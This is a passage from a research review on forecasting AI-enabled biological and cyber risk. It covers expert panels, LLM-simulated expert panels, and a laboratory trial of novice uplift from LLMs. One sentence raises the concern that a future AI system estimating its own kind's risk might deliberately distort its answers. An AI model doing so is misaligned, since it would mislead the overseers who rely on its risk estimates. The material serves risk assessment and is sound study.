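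All the participants had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates. They gave a 90% range for every parameter, both for the current situation and for Righetti's scenario in which AI passes the capability thresholds. An online calculator then showed them the result their answers implied, and they gave an overall judgment, which could differ from that result. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's results and reasons, and could revise their answers.

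The table shows the median overall judgments of the yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic, next to Righetti's own estimates.

| | Current situation | AI past the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| The six subject experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

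The medians are close, but the individual answers varied widely. For some parameters, one participant's entire 90% range was above another's. The reviewers' ranges in the table don't show this, because each one runs from the median of their low answers to the median of their high answers. If three people gave ranges of 1–2%, 5–10% and 20–40%, the table would show 5–10%.

Uncertainty also grew as the participants multiplied more parameters. The high end of their typical range was about ten times the low end for the number of people with the technical ability, about a hundred times for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand times for expected deaths.

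The experts' medians are not quite consistent with each other. Their median chance of an epidemic tripled when AI passed the thresholds, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 a year to 7,000. In Righetti's model, passing the thresholds doesn't change how many people an epidemic kills, so both figures should rise by the same factor. Some experts may have disagreed with that assumption. The mismatch could also arise because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, as it did with the three experts and the two steps.

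The choice of average also matters for Righetti's total. The model's figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year without more advanced AI is the median of 100,000 simulated values, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. If those values roughly follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values, their mean is about four times the median. Someone comparing the risk with the cost of preventing it would normally want the mean.

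Several participants gave overall judgments somewhat different from their calculated results, but Righetti concludes that the model approximated their views well. The similarity is fairly weak support for the model, because participants had just seen the calculated figure and may have stayed close to it. The instructions warned them about the multiple-stage fallacy, but some still found the steps difficult. One wrote that two of the parameters were "too intertwined" to judge one conditional on the other. Another worried that the process would compound errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

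Righetti chose experts who were easy to recruit (a convenience sample), but deliberately included some with different published views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, and Righetti didn't know their opinions beforehand. The draft is a bigger concern, because all 11 participants had read the same estimates in it, so their answers aren't independent checks on those estimates. Righetti accepts that giving participants more information risked anchoring them.

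*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the larger survey described earlier, is a partial check because its respondents hadn't seen Righetti's numbers. By Righetti's comparison, their medians on the most similar questions were 0.3% and about 2%, roughly three times those of the 11 reviewers. The larger survey also counted epidemics caused by laboratory accidents, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the rest could be explained by the reviewers anchoring on Righetti's lower figures.

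## Language models as substitute panel members

SaferAI's nine threat models of cyberattacks together need thousands of estimates, and its nine human experts worked through only one of the models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues gave an LLM the questions and told it to answer as a series of imaginary cybersecurity experts. Lorenz and Fritz built a fuller version of this method, which they call Scalable Delphi. They estimate that a three-round Delphi study with human experts takes three to four months, and point out that organisers can rarely reconvene the panel when the evidence changes.

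### Five invented experts

The organiser first writes short profiles of imaginary experts. For cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz used five, including a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The LLM receives one profile at a time, with the evidence, and produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. An LLM also acts as the facilitator, summarising the numbers and arguments without attributing them to any profile. The LLM then receives each profile again with the summary and can revise its earlier answer. The organiser takes the mean or median of the final answers.

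SaferAI's version leaves out the exchange, because in early trials a second round made little difference to the quality of the estimates. Instead, the prompt has the LLM work out what skills a benchmark task requires, set a lowest and highest plausible value, check for over- or underconfidence, and then settle on a number. One human cybersecurity expert checked all the results for implausible values.

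For an early version, Murray and colleagues had another LLM write the profiles. One profile describes a "Red Team Operator", someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them with permission, as having a "hands-on understanding of what works in real environments".

### SaferAI's human and simulated panels

Murray and colleagues could compare the human and LLM panels only on the one model both had completed, the ransomware attack on a small company. The LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of counts and amounts, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total harm was sometimes more than ten times the LLM's.

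The match on probabilities overstates how closely the panels agree, because both started from the same baseline. Suppose the baseline is 50%, the humans estimate 60% and the LLM estimates 57%. The LLM's probability is only 5% lower than the humans', but its uplift is 30% lower (seven points rather than ten).

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. As the hypothetical AI system became more capable, the human panel's estimates of total harm developed a longer tail of very bad outcomes, while the LLM's estimates had no clear pattern. The LLM sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a harder benchmark task, a mistake two people also made in the malware pilot.

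Narrow ranges can even reverse a result. In two of the nine models, the estimated harm fell below the baseline when attackers gained access to the best AI of the time. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The LLM's explanations mentioned that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, and its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the lopsided baseline ranges it had been given. The second reason has nothing to do with AI's usefulness. The earlier example of 10 to 90 criminal groups, most likely 20, has an average of 30. If an LLM answers 15 to 35, most likely 22, the average is

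(15 + 4 × 22 + 35) / 6 = 23.

The best guess has gone up, but the average that feeds into the total has gone down.

### Predicting missing benchmark scores

Nobody can check an estimate of how often a hypothetical attacker succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one score at a time and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the others, in a single round with no exchange. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship, with the average error in percentage points in brackets.

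| LLM on the panel | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97 (5.7) | 0.97 (4.5) | 0.91 (5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 (6.1) | 0.98 (4.9) | 0.93 (4.9) |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 (6.3) | 0.97 (4.2) | 0.94 (5.0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96 (5.9) | 0.98 (4.0) | 0.92 (5.8) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.94 (7.3) | 0.74 (10.8) | 0.86 (6.0) |
| Average of the other scores | (12.3) | (20.0) | (16.7) |

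Lorenz and Fritz call the first two their frontier models. The next two, which anyone can download, did about as well.

The panels clearly did much better than a simple average. Memory doesn't seem to explain this, since the two frontier models made errors of 13 to 19 points when they had to recall Cybench scores without seeing the other results. But the BountyBench correlations make the panels look better than they are, because the benchmark has three kinds of task and agents score far higher on fixing security flaws than on finding them. Anyone who knew only the average for each kind of task would get a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

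The ranges did worse than the estimates, containing the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This isn't strictly a failure of calibration, because the simulated experts hadn't stated how confident they were in the ranges, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. Still, an organiser who treated them as the lowest and highest plausible values would often be wrong.

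Estimating a missing score in a table is also easier than making the estimates a threat model requires. One simulated expert reasoned that an agent was weaker than one scoring 60% and stronger than one scoring 22.5%, so it probably scored about 30%. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than all those the panel could see, as is the case in most questions about future AI systems.

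### Three human panels repeated

Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 the questions from three human studies. In the first, Murray and colleagues' malware pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by 5 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Any set of answers between the two groups would be within 8.3 points of one of them, so matching one group isn't very hard. SaferAI's own LLM had given answers closer to those of the more cautious humans.

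The second was SaferAI's ransomware study, where the simulated panels' probability estimates were again close to the human experts'. The table shows the final median estimates for two counts, assuming the most capable AI system in the study.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

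Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the LLM SaferAI used, had given much lower estimates of such counts than the humans, while Opus 4.1 gave much higher estimates than the same humans. The prompts differed too, but an organiser who used only one LLM and one prompt would not have seen how much the estimates can vary.

In the third study, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 with high warming, both LLMs gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' 120. For 2300, the two LLMs' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The study came out in 2019, so both models could have learned its results in training, but answers this far from the specialists' don't appear to be recalled from it.

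### A ransom question with two readings

One disagreement between the human and simulated experts in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question, which asked for the average ransom from a successful attack. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which is the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing.

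Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the LLMs' recorded reasoning. After they reworded the question to specify victims who pay, every simulated expert's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, while the Opus 4.1 panel's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

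The LLMs' first reading was understandable, since the question asked about all successful attacks. That reading would be a mistake if the threat model also applied the 30% elsewhere, because it would double-count the victims who don't pay, as in the earlier example of the late bus.

The exchange between rounds made matters worse for Opus 4.1. The one profile that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward". The matching GPT-5.1 profile kept its answer and suggested that the others had confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A good facilitator would have stopped to check the wording at that point.

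### Whether a profile can replace experience

Giving an LLM the profile of an experienced malware analyst does not give it the analyst's experience, but the profile might still help if it led the LLM to draw on different knowledge. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot with five identical superforecaster profiles in place of the five security specialists. The average answers moved by only 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, presumably because the LLM uses what it has learned about malware whichever profile it gets.

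The profiles didn't add much variety either. In the ransomware study, different profiles on the same LLM differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, and the exchange reduced this to 0.5. The same profile on different LLMs differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the exchange. Five profiles on one LLM are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel, and an organiser would get more variety by using several LLMs.

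The LLM's training data includes a lot of writing by practitioners, some of it about failures, so it may contain more information about practice than a theorist would get from reading only journals. But that writing leaves out much tacit knowledge and many failures. Before titotal emailed Philip Moriarty, for example, an LLM playing a diamond experimentalist would have had little to draw on except the theorists' calculations.

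*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs given profiles of real experts with the experts themselves. Six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, answered a survey about AI in their work. Six LLMs then answered it using profiles that matched each person's role, industry and other details. The LLMs' answers matched the experts' only weakly. The experts often disagreed with one another, whereas the LLMs tended towards moderate answers that resembled general best practice. The LLMs also failed to follow how practitioners' answers changed in yearly industry surveys from 2017 to 2025.

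The LLMs were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and they had to give survey answers, not probabilities. The test was also a bit unfair, because some questions were about the respondent's own workplace, which no LLM could know about. But practitioners' knowledge of what happened in their own workplaces is a large part of why anyone asks them.

Neither SaferAI's checks nor Lorenz and Fritz's involved laboratory work. Benchmark scores measure how AI agents do on computer tasks, so an LLM's success at estimating them is little evidence that it could judge how often a beginner's cell culture fails.

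Agreement with human experts can't fill this gap, because the humans may be wrong too. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives a striking case. Fifteen experts predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a web page to see which does better. The experts agreed with each other strongly but were right 48.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.54 between their answers, the number of independent opinions among them was

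15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8.

A panel of 16 LLM votes was likewise worth about two independent votes, and showed the same pattern of agreeing without being right. If LLMs learn a field's conventional wisdom from its writings, they will give the same answers as its experts even where that wisdom is false.

### Cheap to rerun and open to inspection

Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests can't prove the estimates right, and say the same is true of human panels. Part of their case for the method is that an organiser can change an assumption and rerun the panel the same afternoon, since GPT-5.1 completed the ransomware panel in under 11 minutes for about $11. They add that the organiser can read the reasoning behind each number, and that earlier answers don't influence a new run as they might influence a human expert.

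The ransom question is a good example of these advantages. But a human panel's answers revealed the problem there, although the split within each simulated panel might also have raised suspicion. Opus 4.1's written reasons also left out the crucial arithmetic, which appeared only in its reasoning records. The two LLMs were furthest apart on the number of criminal groups, where they gave much the same reasons for very different estimates. Across the study, the kinds of reasons that experts gave explained only about 2% of the variation in their estimates after accounting for the panel and the question.

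Rerunning a panel is useful only if the new answers are better. Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 later measurements of the ice sheets, which differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres per sheet. Its estimates fell by 11% to 28%, and the median for 2300 with high warming fell from 1,178 millimetres to 941. They do not claim that the estimates fell by the right amount. Because reruns cost little, an organiser could also easily keep trying until a panel gives the answer they hoped for, so publishing every run would be sensible.

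Seed questions could provide a better check. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to LLMs and reports that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. The weights helped most when an LLM was reliable on some subjects and not on others. An LLM can answer a thousand or more seed questions, which is more than any human expert would agree to answer. But the questions would have to come from the right kind of practical work, and their answers couldn't be in the LLM's training data.

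*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed simulated panels among other methods. Some worried about the lack of evidence, but there was also a strong desire to test the idea. Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff, write that researchers still have to show that the LLM's estimates are accurate in absolute terms. They also raise a circularity problem, since the LLM is estimating the danger of systems like itself. A shared blind spot about what LLMs can do would affect both the system and the estimate of its risk, and a future system might deliberately distort its answers. Policymakers may trust a human panel more regardless.

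For now, the safest use of language models is probably to pilot the survey. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend them for this but not for replacing experts. A simulated panel costs a few dollars, and a split in its answers between $165,000 and $550,000 can expose an ambiguous question before nine experts spend weeks answering it.

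## Forecasts compared with laboratory results

Most of the estimates described so far can't be checked, because the attacks haven't happened. The best exceptions are forecasts about a laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how well novices would do at certain practical tasks, with and without LLMs.

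### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and LLMs, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Each participant worked alone and had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

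The five tasks were a warm-up, three core tasks (A, B and C) and an extension task, all involving basic laboratory skills. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. They had to succeed at task A before trying task C.

The LLM group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the usual safety filters off. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before they were randomly assigned to groups.

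The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more favorable one later. They did lower the pass mark for one core task after the participants had finished, but before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board. Those companies have an obvious interest in the result, but blind judging leaves little room for that interest to affect it.

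### Five successes against four

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five people did so without LLMs, and four did so with them.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Core task A | 55% | 69% |
| Core task B | 18% | 16% |
| Core task C | 12% | 18% |
| Extension | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

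The p-value for the main measure was 0.759, so if LLMs made no difference, luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

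The best evidence of uplift comes from task A (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 63% of the others (p = 0.025). The LLM group also succeeded at task A about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. But the result for regular attendees is one significant result among several comparisons, and the researchers tested only for an effect in the LLMs' favour, which makes significance easier to reach.

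After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to all five tasks together. The model assumes that LLMs help with the tasks to a broadly similar degree, so it uses results from the other tasks to improve the estimate for a task with few successes. It estimates that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

For the three core tasks together, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the LLM group's actual success rate was 0.79 times the other group's. In the model, most of that shortfall is due to chance. This is reasonable if an LLM that helps with one task is likely to help with the others, and less so if the tasks require different kinds of help. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice.

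Many participants who didn't finish a task still completed part of it. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the LLM group reached 21 of them. These results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth stage of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Still, a larger share of the LLM group began the tasks, which is a real advantage if getting started is the main obstacle for most people.

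### Multiplying the three tasks

The trial also provides a rare check on multiplying steps. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. For the internet-only group, this gives

0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 = 1.2%,

but 6.6% of the group completed all three.

Part of the gap comes from counting the same failures twice. Nobody could try task C without succeeding at task A, so the 12% who succeeded at task C already exclude everyone who failed task A. Dropping task A from the calculation gives 0.18 × 0.12 = 2.2%, which is still only a third of the true figure. The rest of the gap suggests that the same people tended to succeed at both B and C, perhaps because they were more able or persistent, or because they kept turning up.

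If an organiser had asked an expert about each task separately and multiplied the answers, the estimate of overall success would therefore have been more than five times too low, even if the expert had predicted every task's success rate perfectly. This is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy in real data. To avoid it, the organiser would have had to ask what share of the people who succeeded at tasks A and B would also succeed at task C.

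### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the trial's result and with the rates Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning it.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
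| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Every group overestimated the success rate of novices with LLMs. Chance is a poor explanation even for the superforecasters' error, because if the true rate had been the 16% they forecast, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. The whole panel's forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is easier to defend, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

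*Forecasting Social Science* examined 66 research projects with known results and reports that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but that their average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be large.

### How firm the ranking is

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the evidence for that order is fairly weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got p-values of 0.065 for the forecasts with LLMs and 0.179 for those without. Comparing the superforecasters with all the other experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the tests compare means, so a few extreme answers can hide a difference between typical members of each group that shows up in the medians.

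Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new panels at random from the original respondents, allowing repeats. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters' medians were lowest, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems generous if it fails in nearly a quarter of the draws. It still occurs much more often than the one time in six expected by chance.

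The respondents' scores on 12 questions about the trial are somewhat stronger evidence. The top 15 scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If the groups were equally good, there would be less than a 2% chance of no virologist reaching the top 15. But because all 12 questions were about the same trial, a respondent who was too optimistic about novices would probably have got several wrong for the same reason.

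The trial also favoured anyone who tends to give low estimates, because a low result makes that tendency look like skill. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on several questions about biological risk in the 2022 tournament. A trial with a surprisingly high success rate would be a useful second test. Task A came close, as Hong and colleagues write that novices without LLMs did much better at it than the team had anticipated.

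The ranking mostly reflects forecasts of how well novices would do, and much less forecasts of how much LLMs would help them. The virologists' two medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 1.3, almost exactly the estimate from Hong and colleagues' pooled model. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. In percentage points, the two groups expected similar gains, of ten and eight. This comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians needn't match the ratio a typical member had in mind. The virologists badly misjudged how well novices would do, possibly because of their own experience, but they don't seem to have been much worse than the superforecasters at judging how much LLMs would help. Assessing a threat pathway requires both estimates, and a panel can be good at only one of them.

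The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Most of the questions had nothing to do with laboratory work, so this finding doesn't overturn the result from the trial, but it is a reason to keep some virologists among the forecasters.

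### What changed when the results came out

Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results gave a slightly lower median of 0.18%.

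Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but a drop this small could depend on who is in the sample, since the original median for all 77 was already 0.2% in one of the post's charts. The counts are firmer evidence that the trial reassured people, because nearly three times as many lowered their estimate as raised it.

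It makes sense that no respondent's risk estimate fell sharply, because the trial covered only novices working alone on a few skills, with the materials supplied, and an outbreak could come from trained people or from an accident. The respondents did treat such trials as relevant, though. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of participants succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the median risk estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

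The answers also became much more similar after everyone had seen the results and each other's forecasts. The trial may have settled a real disagreement. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, a co-author of the trial argues that it established a baseline for novices' ability, which experts had disagreed about. But respondents may also have shifted their answers towards the group's, as panellists in a Delphi study do. Nobody can yet check the outbreak forecasts.

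### A test score that arrived early

An earlier panel had underestimated AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. This was one of 13 scenarios for what LLMs might be able to do by early 2026. Generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

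Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but tests in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists. LLMs had probably also reached another of the capabilities, one that involved long written answers.

The novices in Active Site's trial could use o3, the LLM whose test score, according to the experts' forecast, would make an epidemic five times as likely. They completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. This doesn't refute the forecast of 1.5%, which covered everyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists. But if the experts expected most of the added risk to come from novices, the trial is a reason to lower that forecast.

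Another of the experts' answers suggests that they gave the test too much weight. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a demanding virology procedure, slightly lower than their median for the test score. Success at the procedure ought to be more alarming than a test score, because it shows what people can do in practice. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign that AI had also improved at everything else.

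Taken together, the two panels expected LLMs to pass written tests later than they did and to help novices in the laboratory more than they did. An organiser who multiplied an underestimated probability by an overestimated effect could get a plausible result and could not detect either error from that result.

### Novices on written tasks

LLMs seem to help novices much more with tasks done outside the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of written and computer-based biology problems to 57 novices. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using LLMs and working without them. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and most did a single long task either with or without LLMs. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those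 without, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87.

Novices using LLMs also beat experts without LLMs on three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the novices' extra time may explain some of their advantage. LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored good answers or didn't know how to ask for them.

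A multiple of 4.16 also sounds larger than the underlying rise in accuracy, which was from 5% to 17% according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study. That is a factor of only 3.4, so the published multiple presumably comes from a model that adjusts for differences between tasks. The table compares these figures with two from Active Site's trial.

| What counts as success | Without LLMs | With LLMs | Gain in points | Ratio |
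|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer to a written biology problem | 5% | 17% | 12 | 3.4 |
| Completing core task A | 55% | 69% | 14 | 1.25 |
| Completing all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | 0.8 |

LLMs raised success rates by about as many percentage points on task A as on the written problems. The relative increase was far larger on the written problems, because hardly anyone could solve those unaided. A panel asked "how much would an LLM help a novice?" could therefore give different correct answers, depending on which task and measure it had in mind.

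The UK's AI Security Institute has found a similar gain on written work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimates that non-experts' odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure are 4.7 times as high with an LLM as with the internet alone. If 20% could do it with the internet alone, about 54% would be able to with an LLM.

AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no success rate for people without an LLM, so this result doesn't measure uplift, even though it looks more worrying than Active Site's. Heavy users may also have succeeded more often because they were the keenest participants. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used LLMs and whether they succeeded at task A.

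Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. Between the second week and the last, the LLM group became less convinced that LLMs were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

Cyberattacks show a similar gap between single tasks and whole operations. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, only half the participants had AI tools. Estimates of uplift for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. When almost everyone in both groups fails, the result is weak evidence about uplift, for the same reason as in Active Site's trial.

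### One task, two kinds of step

One of the core tasks involved planning on a computer before the bench work. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the LLM group's conversations and notebooks for that task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right choices, but the notebooks showed that only 29 were working from a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve people completed the task.

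The success rate at the bench is 12 out of 56 (21%) if requesting the right materials counts as completing the planning step, or 12 out of 29 (41%) if that step requires a workable plan. The 41% may be too high for everyone else, because people who found a good plan were probably more capable than those who didn't. Even so, some failures that looked like poor manual skill came from bad advice, which is relevant to the dispute about tacit knowledge.

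Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 LLMs made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much worse. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. More uplift in planning seems likely, although they tested the newer models' advice, not people following it.

### Newer models without a newer trial

The trial's main result applies to LLMs that are now more than a year old. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

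Other evidence from 2026 is less direct. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The researchers are professionals, so the finding may not apply to novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but they test the AI without a person at the bench.

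Time is a bigger obstacle to repeating the trial than cost. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but the work took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running a trial about every six months and using benchmarks to assess the models released in between.

After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents forecast a median success rate with LLMs of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The middle half of their 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, one extra success raises the rate by 1.3 points, almost the width of that range. The forecasts are also very close to the 5.2% that respondents had just seen, which looks a lot like anchoring. Their median forecast for the first trial was 27%, and they may now have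 corrected too far.

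## Experimentalists and theorists: whose confidence is better founded

Virologists know laboratory work far better than superforecasters do, yet they gave the least accurate forecasts of how novices would do in Active Site's trial. This counts against the argument that organisers should ask practitioners. That argument rests partly on the idea that people who have done a job know how often it goes wrong, so they should be harder to convince that it will go right. Two sociologists of science have made well-known versions of this claim, but a fair amount of evidence also suggests that experimentalists are overconfident.

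### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that people who use technical knowledge without producing it doubt it least. Those who produce it have a fair number of doubts, because they have seen the problems. Outsiders who dislike the technology, or want a different one, doubt it most. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, which is the trough. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that those who know little about it fear it.

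For example, the programmer who wrote a company's payroll software may remember the month it nearly paid everyone twice. The accountant who uses the software trusts its figures, while a salesman for a rival product says the software could fail any day.

MacKenzie's best-known evidence concerns nuclear missiles. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) draws on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation engineers, military officers and senior officials, including the former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. People who worked on the missiles' accuracy were often less sure of it than people who relied on it. Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted more bombers, doubted it more than either group and made it an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

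*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post on a discussion group's blog, objects that the graph's horizontal axis mixes politics with distance from the work, since Goldwater differed from the engineers in both. The objection seems right, but it mostly affects the part of the graph that covers outsiders. An organiser usually chooses between people who do a job and people who rely on it or advise on it, and that part of the graph still makes sense.

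Evar (2011), in *Conditional inevitability*, found the same pattern in a survey of 19 experts on carbon capture and storage in the UK, though with so few people, a handful of different answers could have changed the result. In interviews, the experts were sure about the prospects for using the technology on a large scale, but they questioned several of the technical and policy assumptions this would require. If they had put a probability on each assumption and multiplied them, they might have been less sure about large-scale use.

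### Distance and enchantment

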